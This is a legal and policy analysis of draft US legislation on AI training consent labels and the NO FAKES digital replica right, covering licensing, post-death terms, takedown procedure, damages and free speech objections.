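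A court could order a violator to stop and could award compensatory damages and attorneys' fees. If a developer trained on 2,000 labeled photographs that it could have licensed for $2 each, the photographer might receive $4,000 plus attorneys' fees. If she had registered the photographs in time and a court counted each as a separate work, statutory damages for copyright infringement would be at least $1.5 million. Without registration, Title XIV would be her better route to attorneys' fees, but the damages alone would not deter a large company.

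### How well labels survive

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful test of whether platforms label AI-made files after upload. On 21 September 2026, the researchers uploaded 17 AI-made images and videos to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos among them to YouTube. Fifteen of the 17 files had detectable provenance signals. After a day, the platforms had displayed an AI label on 36 of the 59 uploads: 14 of 17 on Instagram, 10 of 17 on TikTok, 7 of 17 on X and 5 of 8 on YouTube.

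The researchers then downloaded the files they could. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could detect. The test did not include human-made works, but a photographer's manifest uses the same format and would probably be lost too. The ban on platforms removing labels would address this directly, so the consent rule depends on it.

Platforms can also fail to read a label that is still there. A March 2026 audit by Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that Instagram labeled only 15 of 105 AI-made images, while LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67% of the posts. Incompatible formats were part of the reason. Pinterest could read OpenAI's C2PA data but not Google's, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media. An AI developer might have the same trouble and could then argue that it did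 not know a work was labeled.

Watermarks survive some editing. In an analysis carried by GDN Online, Reuters tested 40 images from Meta's Muse Image generator. Meta's detector recognized every original but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size.

Deliberate removal is harder to prevent. In *WARP*, Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026) tested 32 image watermarks against 34 kinds of editing and attack, and none withstood all of them. Many survived moderate compression but not rotation. The most damaging attacks used a generative model to redraw the picture, replacing the watermark along with the original pixels.

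Watermarks that an AI generator embeds while making an image survived redrawing best. A photographer or painter can only add a watermark afterwards, and watermarks added that way were the most vulnerable to redrawing. The strongest available watermarks therefore protect AI images rather than the human works that section 1405(c) is meant to cover.

Signed manifests have weaknesses too. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes changing the time on one signed image and the location on another without the checking software detecting it. Someone also used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-made image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one approved checking tool still accepted the signature while another rejected it. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year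 later, although nobody had changed the file. Title XIV does not specify whether a work with an expired signature still counts as labeled.

### Works already online

Very few works have labels today. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports manifests on 15 of 6,845 images sampled from websites, or 0.22%. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, which suggests that those images were AI-generated. The consent rule would not protect an image with no human author. IPTC also checked 502 publishers for the add-on that states a training preference and found it only at IPTC itself.

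An owner can add a manifest to an old photograph or recording, but this does not change the copies that other people have already posted or developers have collected. The draft defines covered content as a "digital representation" of a work, which suggests that each file needs its own label. On that reading, a songwriter who labeled her recordings now would gain no protection against a developer that used old, unlabeled copies.

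She has a better argument based on the words "associated with". C2PA's implementation guidance allows manifests to be stored outside the file, including for text. She could put her songs in a public registry and argue that its records are associated with every copy. She would still have to show that the developer knew about the records, perhaps by sending them to the developer before it trained its next model. A court might reject this argument because it would turn a rule about labels into a general ban on training without consent.

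Even where the rule clearly applied, it might not bring creators much money at first. Only about one in 450 images has a label, so a developer could filter out the labeled ones and lose almost nothing. That would satisfy a photographer who wanted to keep her work out of AI, but not one who wanted to be paid for it. Photographers seeking payment would have more bargaining power only if cameras and editing software added labels by default and platforms stopped removing them.

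## The federal right over voice and likeness

Title XII, the NO FAKES Act, would give a singer a claim based on her voice itself if someone cloned it for a new recording. A provenance label would not help her in that case because it belongs to a particular file. Title XII is the oldest of the four creator titles. Blackburn had worked on it with three other senators for nearly two and a half years before she put it in her draft.

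### From "Heart on My Sleeve" to Title XII

In April 2023 an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI imitations of Drake and The Weeknd. It drew hundreds of thousands of listens within days and was heading for the streaming charts when the services removed it, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Tillis, Klobuchar Announce Draft Of Bill To Protect Voice* (2023), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. Manatt's *A Federal Right of Publicity for the Age of AI?* reported that the DJ David Guetta posted a track imitating Eminem's voice the same year but said he did not intend to use it commercially. An AI version of Tom Hanks advertised a dental plan without his permission.

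On 12 October 2023, Blackburn released a discussion draft with Chris Coons of Delaware and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, both Democrats, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican. Coons has been the lead sponsor of every Senate version since then, with Blackburn listed first among the cosponsors, so Title XII is largely a Democrat's bill.

In *Draft Digital Replica Bill Risks Living Performers' Rights over AI-Generated Replacements*, the law professor Rothman (2023) doubted that famous performers needed a new right, arguing that Drake, The Weeknd and Hanks already had "slam-dunk" claims under state law. The harder problem was section 230, because appeals courts disagree on whether its exception for intellectual property covers state publicity claims. Where courts hold that it does not, performers struggle to make platforms remove fakes. Rothman suggested amending section 230 instead, which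 would have been simpler but would have done little for people in states with weak publicity laws.

The first text, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2023* (2023), was four pages long. It made it a violation to produce a replica without consent, even if its maker never shared it. Sheffner (2024), testifying for the Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, called the draft thoughtful but warned that Congress would be regulating the content of speech.

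The sponsors then rewrote the text twice. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2024* (2024) added time limits on licenses, a general knowledge requirement and a takedown system. The studios now supported the bill, along with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the record labels' trade group, according to Rothman's *NO FAKES Act Introduced in Senate* (2024). The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2025* (2025) expanded the takedown rules and stopped treating private production as a violation. Google and OpenAI backed that version, according to Mondaq's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act with Broader Industry Support*. The bill had grown to 39 pages, which Rothman's *Revised NO FAKES Act Still Poses Danger of Our Losing Control* (2025) attributed to the interests of Google and other large technology companies.

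| | 2023 draft | 2024 bill | 2025 bill and Title XII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a replica without sharing it | Violation | Violation if the maker knows it is unauthorized | No violation |
| Licenses during life | No time limit, but a lawyer or union agreement required | Ten years, no lawyer required | Same as 2024 |
| Term after death | 70 years | Ten years, renewable up to 70 | Same as 2024 |
| Replica tools | No specific rule | Possible liability for users' replicas if the tool is meant for unauthorized ones | Direct liability if the tool targets identified people |
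| Companies that can sue over a recording artist's replica | Those with exclusive recording contracts | Exclusive distributors too | Same as 2024 |

The 2025 bill gained 12 sponsors but never left committee, according to BillTrack50. Blackburn copied it into Title XII almost word for word. One difference is the cutoff date that determines which state laws would survive. Two months after she released her draft, she and her colleagues introduced a revised version as a separate bill, S. 4591.

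### What counts as a digital replica

A digital replica can be a sound recording, an image, a video or a transmission, if it is highly realistic and readily identifiable as a particular person. The 2023 draft covered only fakes that were "nearly indistinguishable" from the real person, a phrase its drafters left in brackets for discussion. Under the newer wording, a clone with an audible glitch could still count if listeners recognized the voice.

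The definition covers performances the person never gave, as well as actual performances by the person whose "fundamental character" someone has materially altered.

Two recordings show the difference between a replica and a restored performance. In 2024, Universal used AI to make a Spanish version of "Rockin' Around the Christmas Tree" in Brenda Lee's voice, with her approval. Title XII would require such approval because Lee never sang the Spanish words. For the Beatles' "Now and Then", released in 2023, the producers used AI to separate John Lennon's voice from the piano on an old home tape. That would probably not be a replica, because Lennon sang those words and the software only cleaned up his performance.

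Title XII also excludes sampling, remixing, mastering and remastering authorized by the copyright holder. The label usually owns the copyright in a recording, so Title XII would not require it to get a singer's permission to remix her vocals. The text does not define remixing. If a label used AI to change the melody she sang, it might call the result a remix, while she would argue that the fundamental character of her performance had changed.

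The definition excludes human impersonators because no computer generates their voices. It also excludes the use of Drake's name alone, and a song in his style if the voice is not recognizably his. The right is therefore narrower than a general right of publicity, as Paul Hastings' *The Next Music Asset* pointed out.

Everyone, famous or not, would hold the right. A teacher whose students made a fake video of her could invoke the right even if she had never earned money from her face or voice. Some state laws, by contrast, protect only people whose identity has commercial value.

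Because the right belongs to everyone, an advertiser could face complaints over a coincidental resemblance. If it generates an imaginary person, the face will probably resemble somebody's, and if that person complained, the advertiser would find it harder to claim ignorance. Title XII has no exception for this. In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee added one to S. 4591, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), for purely coincidental resemblance to someone who has no public recognition or whose voice or likeness has no commercial value.

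### Licenses and the risk of signing the right away

The right would be property, but nobody could assign it, meaning transfer ownership, while alive. A songwriter can sell her copyrights to a publisher outright, but she could only license her voice. An adult's license would be valid only if it met these conditions:

- it lasts no more than ten years;
- it is in writing, with the signature of the person or an "authorized representative"; and
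- it includes a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses.

The draft makes a license valid "only to the extent" that it stays within the ten-year limit, so the first ten years of a 25-year license would probably stand. The two sides could sign a new license afterwards.

A license to use the voice or likeness of someone under 18 can last at most five years, requires court approval, and ends when the person turns 18.

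These limits do not apply if a collective bargaining agreement that addresses digital replicas governs the license. C-IP2's *NO FAKES Act* (2024) linked this exception to the deal that ended SAG-AFTRA's 2023 strike against the film studios. The union can negotiate protections that an unknown actor could not get alone. But the exception also removes the court's role for child actors, and Title XII sets no minimum standard for the union's agreement.

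A replica made under a license can stay in use after the license ends, which weakens the limits on how long a license can last. Suppose a singer licenses her voice to a label from 2028 to 2038, and the label makes 200 songs with it. In 2039 the label could not make another song with her voice, but it could keep selling the 200 if the license had allowed their sale. Likewise, a 16-year-old's license would end at 18, but the replicas made under it could remain on sale.

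Rothman's main worry is that performers would lose control of their voices through contracts. Rothman warned in *Reintroduced No FAKES Act Still Needs Revision* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) that a representative could license a person's replica without that person's knowledge. Many young athletes, singers and models have already signed overreaching management contracts. For example, a new singer might give her first manager broad authority, and the manager could then license her voice for ten years of advertising. If the manager's signature was valid, her replica could endorse a product she had never heard of, and she would have no claim under Title XII.

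The required description of uses might not prevent this. Rothman asked whether "in audio-visual works" would be specific enough. If so, a license could cover almost any film or video, including pornography. An exclusive license could also restrict the performer's own work. If an actor had licensed all replicas of himself to one studio, a second studio might need the first's permission to make him look thirty years younger with visual effects.

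Defenders of the bill have replied that its licensing rules themselves protect people. Daily Journal's *The NO FAKES Act is urgent, carefully crafted and constitutionally sound* emphasized the requirements for written consent and a specific description. The ten-year limit improves on the 2023 draft, which let a performer license her replica forever. But the 2023 draft also required her to have a lawyer unless a union agreement applied, and the sponsors dropped that requirement in 2024. Without it, a person could perhaps license her voice by clicking "I agree" in an app, since American law often accepts electronic signatures.

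The later committee version of S. 4591 addresses part of the criticism by requiring living adults to sign their own licenses, although representatives could still sign for children. It keeps the rule that replicas can stay in use after a license ends.

Neither version would apply to conduct under contracts signed before enactment. If a singer gave her label control of her voice "in any technology" in 2020, she could not use Title XII against the label for cloning her voice under that contract. She would have to argue that the contract's wording did not cover AI, or rely on state law.

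### How long the right lasts after death

After a person's death, the right would pass to their heirs, who could sell it outright. It would last ten years after the death, and the owner could then renew it for five years at a time, up to a limit of 70 years after the death. For each renewal, the person's voice or likeness must have been used publicly with authorization during the last two years of the current term. Within the same two years, the owner must also file a notice with the Copyright Office swearing that the use took place. If the owner missed a renewal, the right would end permanently.

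Kenny Rogers died on 20 March 2020. If Title XII became law, his heirs would hold the right over his voice and likeness until 20 March 2030 without filing anything. To keep it after that, they would need authorized public use and a notice between March 2028 and March 2030. If they renewed it every time, the right would last until March 2090.

Title XII is much harder to apply to Elvis Presley, who died on 16 August 1977. It covers people who died before enactment, which seems to include him. But the right terminates when a period ends without renewal. His first ten-year period ended in 1987, and his estate could not have filed a renewal notice for a right that did not exist. Read literally, the text means Presley's federal right would have expired almost forty years before Congress created it.

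Presley's estate could argue that Congress must have meant to include him, because the title covers any individual "regardless of" the date of death. It could ask the Copyright Office, which would have the power to resolve ambiguities in the registration rules, to treat the missed renewals as if they had been made and to accept a notice before the current five-year period ends in August 2027. However, the clause on earlier deaths would still have a purpose if it didn't cover Presley, since it would protect people like Rogers who died less than ten years before enactment. The literal reading is therefore stronger, and the estate would probably have no federal right under Title XII.

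Some estates would have a right but very little time to file to keep it. Glen Campbell, for example, died on 8 August 2017. If Congress enacted the title on 1 January 2027, it would take effect on 30 June, and his estate would have 39 days to file. The Copyright Office would first have to write the filing rules.

| Singer | Date of death | End of first ten years | Latest possible end | Federal right if Title XII took effect on 30 June 2027 |
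|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenny Rogers | 20 March 2020 | 2030 | 2090 | Yes |
| Glen Campbell | 8 August 2017 | 2027 | 2087 | Yes, but renewal due within 39 days |
| Elvis Presley | 16 August 1977 | 1987 | 2047 | Probably none |
| Hank Williams | 1 January 1953 | 1963 | 2023 | None |

The 2023 draft would have treated Presley better, because it gave heirs a flat 70 years with no renewals. The Judiciary Committee has since addressed the gap in its version of S. 4591, which would let the estate of someone who died at least ten years before enactment register within 90 days of the law taking effect, if it could show authorized public use in the two years before enactment. Presley's estate should easily meet that requirement, and its right could then last until 2047. An estate in Campbell's position could also use the extra time. Hank Williams's heirs would still have no right, because more than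 70 years have passed since his death.

Rothman objected that families who sell replicas of the dead could keep the right for decades, while families who want to prevent replicas would lose it after ten years. The objection is strongest for people who were never famous. A singer's family could probably keep the right without selling any AI replicas, by pointing to her old recordings. Title XII requires public use of the voice or likeness, but not necessarily in a replica, and the committee version of S. 4591 expressly counts the sale of old recordings and films. A private person's family would need some other authorized public use of her voice or face, such as a memorial website, and would have to persuade the Copyright Office or a court that it counted.

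Rothman also warned that the new right would increase an estate's taxable value, which might force heirs to license replicas to pay the tax. This would affect few families, because the federal estate tax generally applies only to estates above $15 million for people who die in 2026. But it could matter to a star's heirs if her voice was worth more than the cash she left.

A larger concern is that living singers could have to compete with replicas of dead stars' voices. A label that licensed such a voice could release new songs without paying for studio time or a tour. The ten-year limit on licenses applies only while the person is alive, so heirs could license the voice for the whole remaining term. Without any federal right, though, anyone might be able to use the voice for free in states that do not protect it, which would be worse for living singers.

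### Liability for publishing a replica

The first kind of liability is for making an unauthorized replica available to the public, for example by posting, broadcasting or selling it. Someone who cloned Drake's voice at home and kept the recording private would not violate Title XII. Separate exclusions cover uses such as news, documentaries and satire.

The draft's limit to public uses leaves out one of the most harmful uses of voice cloning. A criminal might phone a grandmother in her grandson's cloned voice and ask for money. The call is a transmission, but only one person hears it, so a court would probably not consider it public, though fraud laws would still apply. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, presented S. 4591 as a response to scammers, but that bill has the same limit. Both the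 draft and S. 4591 would work better against a fake celebrity endorsement on a public website.

A person who publishes a replica is liable only if they know that it is a replica and that the right holder did not authorize it, or if they deliberately avoid finding out. Carelessness is not enough. A radio station that played "Heart on My Sleeve" in the honest belief that Drake had recorded it would not be liable. If Drake's lawyer then told the station that the song was an unauthorized replica and the station played it again, it could be liable.

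For online services, the test is whether they have received a proper notice or a court order, or have deliberately avoided receiving one. This suits a platform with millions of unreviewed uploads, but Title XII applies the same test to everything a covered service does, including what it publishes itself. If a social media company made an unauthorized replica of a singer and posted it on its own platform, it could argue that it was not liable until she sent a notice. A record label that posted the same replica on its own website would be liable from the start if it knew.

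### Liability for replica tools

The second kind of liability is for offering a product or service that makes replicas. Title XII covers a tool if it meets any of three tests:

1. Its primary design purpose is to produce replicas of one or more "specifically identified" people without authorization.
2. It has only limited commercial value apart from producing such replicas.
3. Its provider markets it for producing them, or knowingly works with someone who does.

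Congress used a similar three-part test in 1998 for tools that break the digital locks on films and music.

An app called "Sing Like Drake" would meet the first test, unless Drake had licensed it. A menu of 500 unlicensed celebrity voices would too, because the text covers "individuals" as well as a single person. A hobbyist who trained a model on Drake's voice and posted it for download could also be liable, since the first test does not require a sale.

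Most general-purpose AI tools would fall outside all three. A chatbot, video generator or music generator has many other uses and does not target a specific person. Even a program that clones any voice from a ten-second sample would probably fall outside them, because its developer has not identified whose voice the user will upload. That could be true even if most users cloned celebrities. The developer would lose this protection if it advertised the program by offering to imitate a named star.

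The 2024 bill gave such programs less protection. A developer could have faced claims over its users' replicas if most of them were unauthorized, because the bill's tests referred to unauthorized replicas in general rather than replicas of identified people. The 2025 bill made toolmakers directly liable but covered fewer of them. Title XII also protects the makers of all other tools from liability for replicas that users publish, including liability for contributing to the violation.

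A company that is not an online service is liable only if it knows, or deliberately avoids knowing, that its product is the kind Title XII prohibits. An app store or other online service is liable only if it has received a notice or court order, or has deliberately avoided receiving one.

The case for this approach is that voice cloning programs have legitimate uses, such as restoring speech to people who have lost it, dubbing films and reading audiobooks. A developer liable for every misuse might withdraw its program or block legitimate users. The drawback is that performers have to pursue each person who misuses the tool, often without knowing who they are. Rothman thought Congress should require providers of replica tools to do something to limit unauthorized use. One way would be to make them check that users have permission for the voices they upload, but Title XII does not require this.

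### Why record companies could sue

The person depicted could sue, as could anyone else who held the right to authorize replicas of that person. A parent or guardian could sue for a child. Title XII adds a special rule for recording artists, which lets a company sue if it has:

- a contract for the artist's exclusive services as a recording artist; or
- an exclusive license to distribute or transmit at least one work that captures the artist's audio performance.

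A film studio could sue over a replica of one of its actors only if it had acquired the right to authorize the replica.

The labels have a financial reason to want this rule. A label that has spent money on an artist's next album could lose sales to a fake one, and its copyright would not help if the fake only imitated the artist's voice. The rule can also help artists, because a singer with a small following might never find a fake or be able to afford a lawsuit, while a label has lawyers and staff who already look for infringing music online.

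The second category is very broad. A distributor with an exclusive license for one old single could sue over a clone of the singer's voice in an unrelated song. The text refers to a company that "has" entered into a contract and does not expressly require the contract to still be in force, so even a former label might qualify. Several companies could sue over the same replica, and Title XII does not specify how they would divide damages or whether the singer would receive a share.

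Rothman suggested in 2023 that a label might sue its own artist under the right. If a singer made an AI duet with herself and posted it without telling her label, the label's power to sue under Title XII would not by itself make the duet unlawful. A replica violates the title only if the right holder has not authorized it, and the singer is a right holder. The label might still have a claim for breach of her recording contract.

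The answer is less clear if she has given the label an exclusive license over her replicas. The label would then be a right holder too, and the text does not specify whose authorization counts when they disagree. The label could argue that she had given up the power to approve replicas until the license ended. Congress could settle this by stating that nobody violates the title by using a replica of their own voice or likeness, which would leave any dispute with the label to contract law.

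## Takedowns, damages and the free speech dispute

Title XII lets people request the removal of online fakes of themselves through a takedown procedure similar to the one for copyright. The procedure doesn't require a judge, which makes it fast and cheap for the person imitated, but lawful videos could be removed before a court has considered them.

### Following one notice

Suppose a country singer finds a song in her cloned voice on a video platform. Under Title XII, she would send a written notice to the platform's designated agent, the contact it has registered to receive complaints. The notice must include:

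- her signature, which can be electronic;
- the name of the person imitated;
- enough detail for the platform to find the song;
- her contact details; and
- a statement that she believes in good faith that the song is an unauthorized use of a replica.

The singer's label could send the takedown notice instead of her, because anyone with the right to sue can send one. A manager would have to state that he had authority to act for her. No sender would have to make a sworn statement or explain why the song was not a parody.

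The platform would then have to remove the song "as soon as is technically and practically feasible" and take reasonable steps to notify both the singer and the uploader. The text sets no deadline in hours, whereas the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 law on intimate images posted without consent, gives platforms 48 hours. A volunteer who runs a small forum could comply more easily with Title XII, but neither the volunteer nor the singer could be sure when the time for removal had run out.

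After processing the notice, some platforms would also have to remove later uploads that match the song's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies one particular piece of material. Each platform could choose its own fingerprinting technique, as long as it was effectively certain not to confuse two different files. A cryptographic hash would qualify, but it would not match a copy with one second trimmed off. YouTube's system for copyrighted music can recognize many edited copies, but Title XII would not require anything that capable. Copies uploaded before the notice would each have to be identified in a notice too.

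Fingerprints can also block lawful uses. If a newspaper posted the same file to show readers that the song was fake, the file would match, and the platform would have to remove it to keep its protection. The text includes no step for the platform to consider why someone posted a matching file.

The conditions for avoiding liability depend on the type of service:

| Service | Register an agent | Remove matching uploads | Close repeat violators' accounts |
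|---|---|---|---|
| Sites mainly for user uploads, such as YouTube and TikTok | Required | Yes | No |
| Music services that accept user uploads | Required | Yes | No |
| Search engines | Optional | No | No |
| Other services with user uploads, such as app stores and web hosts | Optional | No | Yes, in appropriate circumstances |

A search engine or web host that did not register would lose the safe harbor and be liable once it knew about an unauthorized replica, even without a formal notice. Companies that only provide an internet connection would be exempt.

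The registration rule has no exception for small sites. A fan forum's failure to register an agent, if it mainly carries users' uploads, would by itself establish that it had not made a good faith effort to comply, which exposes it to the highest damages. But a valid notice has to go to a designated agent, so a forum without one could argue that it never received a valid notice. A court might find that the forum had deliberately avoided notice, which is enough for liability. A volunteer who had never heard of the law would have a reasonable defense.

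### Identifying the uploader and punishing false notices

The singer could get a subpoena from a court clerk to find out who uploaded the song. The procedure closely follows section 512(h) of the Copyright Act and has the same weakness, because no judge has to review the complaint first. She would have to swear that she would use the uploader's identity only to protect her rights under the title, but nobody would have to warn the uploader. A mayor could use such a subpoena to identify an anonymous satirist without filing a lawsuit. Title XII does not mention the ordinary federal rules for objecting to subpoenas, which Title XIII expressly adopts, but a judge would probably still hear an objection from a platform or from an uploader who learned of the subpoena in time.

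The main protection against abuse is a penalty for false notices. Someone who knowingly misrepresents an important fact in a notice would owe the uploader or the platform $25,000 per notice, or their actual losses and legal costs if those were higher. Failing to check in good faith whether the material is a digital replica would count as a knowing misrepresentation. Title XII is stricter on false notices than copyright law, which has no minimum penalty for them.

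However, the sender has to check only whether the material is a replica, not whether the title allows it. A governor who complained about a realistic parody of himself would pass that check, because the parody is a replica. He might still be liable if he claimed the parody was illegal when he knew the law allowed it, but the uploader would have to prove what he knew.

Under the March draft, an uploader who wants a removed video restored would have to sue the sender of the takedown notice within 14 days of learning about the removal. The platform could then restore the video without owing damages for doing so, but it would not have to.

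### Monitoring and section 230

Both Title XII and the separate NO FAKES bill, S. 4591, provide that a service does not have to monitor for replicas or look for facts about them, except as the takedown and fingerprint rules require. A platform would have to compare new uploads with its list of fingerprints, so it would scan a lot of material, but only for files that someone had already reported. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) overstated this duty when it reported that S. 4591 would require platforms to monitor all AI-generated likeness content.

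A clause in Title XII of the draft relies on the intellectual property exception in section 230, the liability shield for online services, but Title III would repeal the whole section. Given the two titles' start dates, the clause would matter for only about eighteen months.

The repeal would change little for replica claims, because Title XII has its own notice requirement and safe harbor. It would matter more for other claims about the same material. If the cloned song falsely accused a rival singer of theft, the rival could sue the platform for defamation, and the platform might be liable even if it had removed the song under Title XII.

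Section 230 also protects services that remove material in good faith. Its repeal would make it easier for uploaders to sue over wrongful removals, and Title XII gives platforms no equivalent protection. But most platforms' terms of service let them remove almost anything, so few such lawsuits would succeed. S. 4591 does not repeal section 230, so its intellectual property clause would have a lasting effect.

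### What a violation would cost

Title XII sets fixed sums for each work that contains an unauthorized replica. The singer could claim these amounts without registering anything or proving a loss:

| Who is liable for one cloned song | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| A fan who knowingly uploaded it | Fixed | $5,000 |
| An advertiser that knowingly used it on its own website | Fixed | $25,000 |
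| A platform that tried in good faith to comply but failed | Fixed | $25,000 |
| A platform that made no good faith effort, after 10 plays | 10 × $5,000 | $50,000 |
| The same platform, after 150 or more plays | 150 × $5,000, the maximum | $750,000 |

A platform that met all the safe harbor conditions would owe nothing. The $25,000 would apply to a platform that tried to comply but, for example, missed a later upload of the same file. For a platform that didn't try to comply, the $5,000 would apply to every display, copy and transmission, so damages for a popular song could reach the maximum within minutes.

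The damages for prohibited replica tools are similar, but an online service that had not tried to comply would owe a flat $750,000 per tool.

Judges would have little room to reduce these amounts. Unlike copyright law, Title XII has no range of awards and no rule that a compilation counts as one work. A teenager who uploaded ten cloned songs as an album could owe $50,000, even if she made no money from them.

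The singer could instead claim her actual losses if they were higher than the fixed $25,000, plus any profits from the replica not already counted in those losses. For example, if an advertiser cloned her voice to avoid paying her usual $60,000 fee, she could seek the $60,000 plus any additional profit she could trace to the clone. Someone with no market for their voice would usually do better with the fixed sum.

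Punitive damages are available only for willful violations in which the defendant acted with malice or fraud, or knew or deliberately avoided knowing that the conduct broke the law. A fan who knew that a song was an unauthorized replica but had never heard of the NO FAKES Act would probably not owe them. The title does not cap punitive damages, although the Constitution bars grossly excessive awards.

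Legal fees could cost individuals more than the damages. A winning plaintiff would always recover reasonable attorney's fees, while a winning defendant would recover them only if the plaintiff had not sued in good faith. A comedian sued for $5,000 over a parody could therefore win and still owe her own lawyer far more than that.

A label stating that AI made the song would not be a defense, because the right is meant to protect consent rather than prevent deception. A labeled clone can still take listeners from the singer or put her voice in an advertisement she would have refused. The rule makes less sense for a clip that doesn't compete with anyone or mislead listeners, and it gives people one less reason to label such clips voluntarily.

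### What people could still publish

Title XII excludes several kinds of use, each with its own condition:

- **News, public affairs and sports.** The replica must be the subject of the report or materially relevant to it.
- **Documentary, historical and biographical works.** The replica must depict the person as themselves, and some fictionalization is allowed. The work must not create the false impression that it is an authentic one in which the person took part.
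- **Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody.** The use must be "consistent with the public interest" in a genuine work of that kind.
- **Fleeting or negligible uses.**
- **Advertisements for any of these.** The replica must be relevant to the subject of the advertised work.

None of these exclusions covers sexually explicit replicas.

A fake campaign advertisement that Christopher Kohls posted in July 2024 illustrates how the parody exclusion might work. In it, a clone of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. Kohls labeled the video a parody. California then passed a law against deceptive election deepfakes, and a federal judge blocked most of it after Kohls sued.

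Under Title XII, a court would probably find that the video was a parody. The label would not be a defense by itself, but it would help show that Kohls was joking. Harris's lawyers could still argue that the video misled voters and was therefore not "consistent with the public interest". That phrase would let a judge decide whether a political joke is good for the public, and Congress could easily remove it. Kohls's larger problem would be that, if Harris sent a notice, the platform would have a strong reason to remove the video immediately, whatever a court might decide months later.

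The exclusion would probably not cover a realistic video of a governor announcing a tax she never proposed, if the video contained no joke or comment. Whoever posted it would have to rely directly on the First Amendment.

A studio might make a film about Kenny Rogers without his heirs' permission, using AI to put his face on an actor and clone his voice for the dialogue. Both uses would probably qualify as biographical. Rogers died in 2020, so few viewers would think he had taken part, and the credits could remove any doubt. A fabricated "lost interview" in a documentary would be much riskier.

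The singing scenes would be harder because the biographical exclusion does not cover a replica in a musical recording synchronized with a film, except to the extent that the First Amendment protects it. To have a cloned Rogers sing "The Gambler", the studio would need either permission from his heirs or a successful First Amendment defense. The rule therefore protects the market for original recordings better than it protects filmmakers. The studio could avoid the problem by licensing the original recording from the record company or hiring a human impersonator, though it would still need the usual rights to the song.

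### The First Amendment objections

Critics object that the title would require people to get permission to publish any realistic replica unless they could show that it fit an exclusion. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued that this goes well beyond the state right of publicity, which generally covers celebrities and commercial uses such as advertising.

The right can cover harmless uses. Suppose a woman posts a labeled clip in which a digital replica of a country star wishes her grandmother a happy birthday. The clip doesn't fit the exceptions for news, biography, criticism or parody, and the replica is too prominent to count as fleeting. The star's record label could demand $5,000 even though nobody is deceived or loses money.

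Several Supreme Court decisions support the critics:

- In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Court held that a law restricting speech because of its content must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. Title XII arguably restricts speech by content, because a judge would have to look at whose face appears and whether the video is satire.
- In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. The justices did not agree on a single test, but most of them thought that the government could not punish lies so broadly. Title XII does not require a lie, or any proof of harm.
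- In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Court protected a crude magazine parody of a famous preacher, who had sued for emotional distress.

If a court applied the *Reed* test, it would ask whether a narrower law could achieve the same purpose. Congress could limit the right to advertising and competing performances, or to fakes that deceive people. It could also make a clear label a defense, which Title XII expressly rules out.

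Supporters can rely on *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), the Supreme Court's only decision on the right of publicity. A television station had broadcast a human cannonball's entire 15-second act without his consent. The Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the station, partly because the broadcast threatened the economic value of the performance. A cloned song that competes with a singer's own records poses a similar threat. Lower courts have also allowed claims over realistic digital likenesses. In 2013, a federal appeals court let former college football player Ryan Hart pursue a claim over his avatar in a video game.

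These precedents make Title XII fairly secure when it is applied to music and advertising. They give much weaker support to a claim by a politician, who does not earn a living by selling performances. A court would be more likely to block particular uses of the title than to strike down all of it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that someone challenging an entire law on free speech grounds must show that its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its lawful ones. Title XII could lawfully be applied in many cases, including those involving fake endorsements and cloned albums.

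In a July 2025 letter, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups predicted that the earlier bill would "struggle to survive constitutional review". That prediction is probably too strong for the title as a whole. Their warning that the bill could do substantial damage before courts reviewed it is more persuasive, because platforms would remove material without waiting for a judge.

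### Why platforms might remove too much

NetChoice, a technology industry group, made the same point about S. 4591, arguing that it gives platforms "a dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful material (Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026)). A simple calculation supports this argument. If a platform receives a notice about a video and thinks there is a 95% chance that a court would call it a lawful parody, leaving it up would still carry an expected cost of at least $1,250 (5% of $25,000) before legal fees. A video with 10,000 views might earn the platform a few dozen dollars, and removing it would usually cost nothing.

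Under Title XII, a platform that has registered an agent and reasonably believes that the material "does not qualify as a digital replica" would owe only actual damages if a court disagreed. This would help with a cartoon, a human impersonator or a genuine recording that a politician falsely called a fake, but not with a realistic parody, which is a replica even if the title allows it. Extending the protection to platforms that reasonably believe an exclusion applies would remove much of the incentive to take down lawful videos, but S. 4591 does not make that change.

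The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups opposed S. 4591 in a letter urging Congress to examine existing remedies and solve proven problems with narrower laws. The Cato Institute said that several politicians support the bill because they want to suppress embarrassing misinformation that the Constitution protects. If so, both politicians and singers would request takedowns.

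Some Republicans on the Senate Judiciary Committee had similar doubts. Ted Cruz of Texas questioned whether the bill did enough to protect AI parodies, according to Complete Music Update (2026). Mike Lee of Utah warned against chilling speech in the effort to protect creators.

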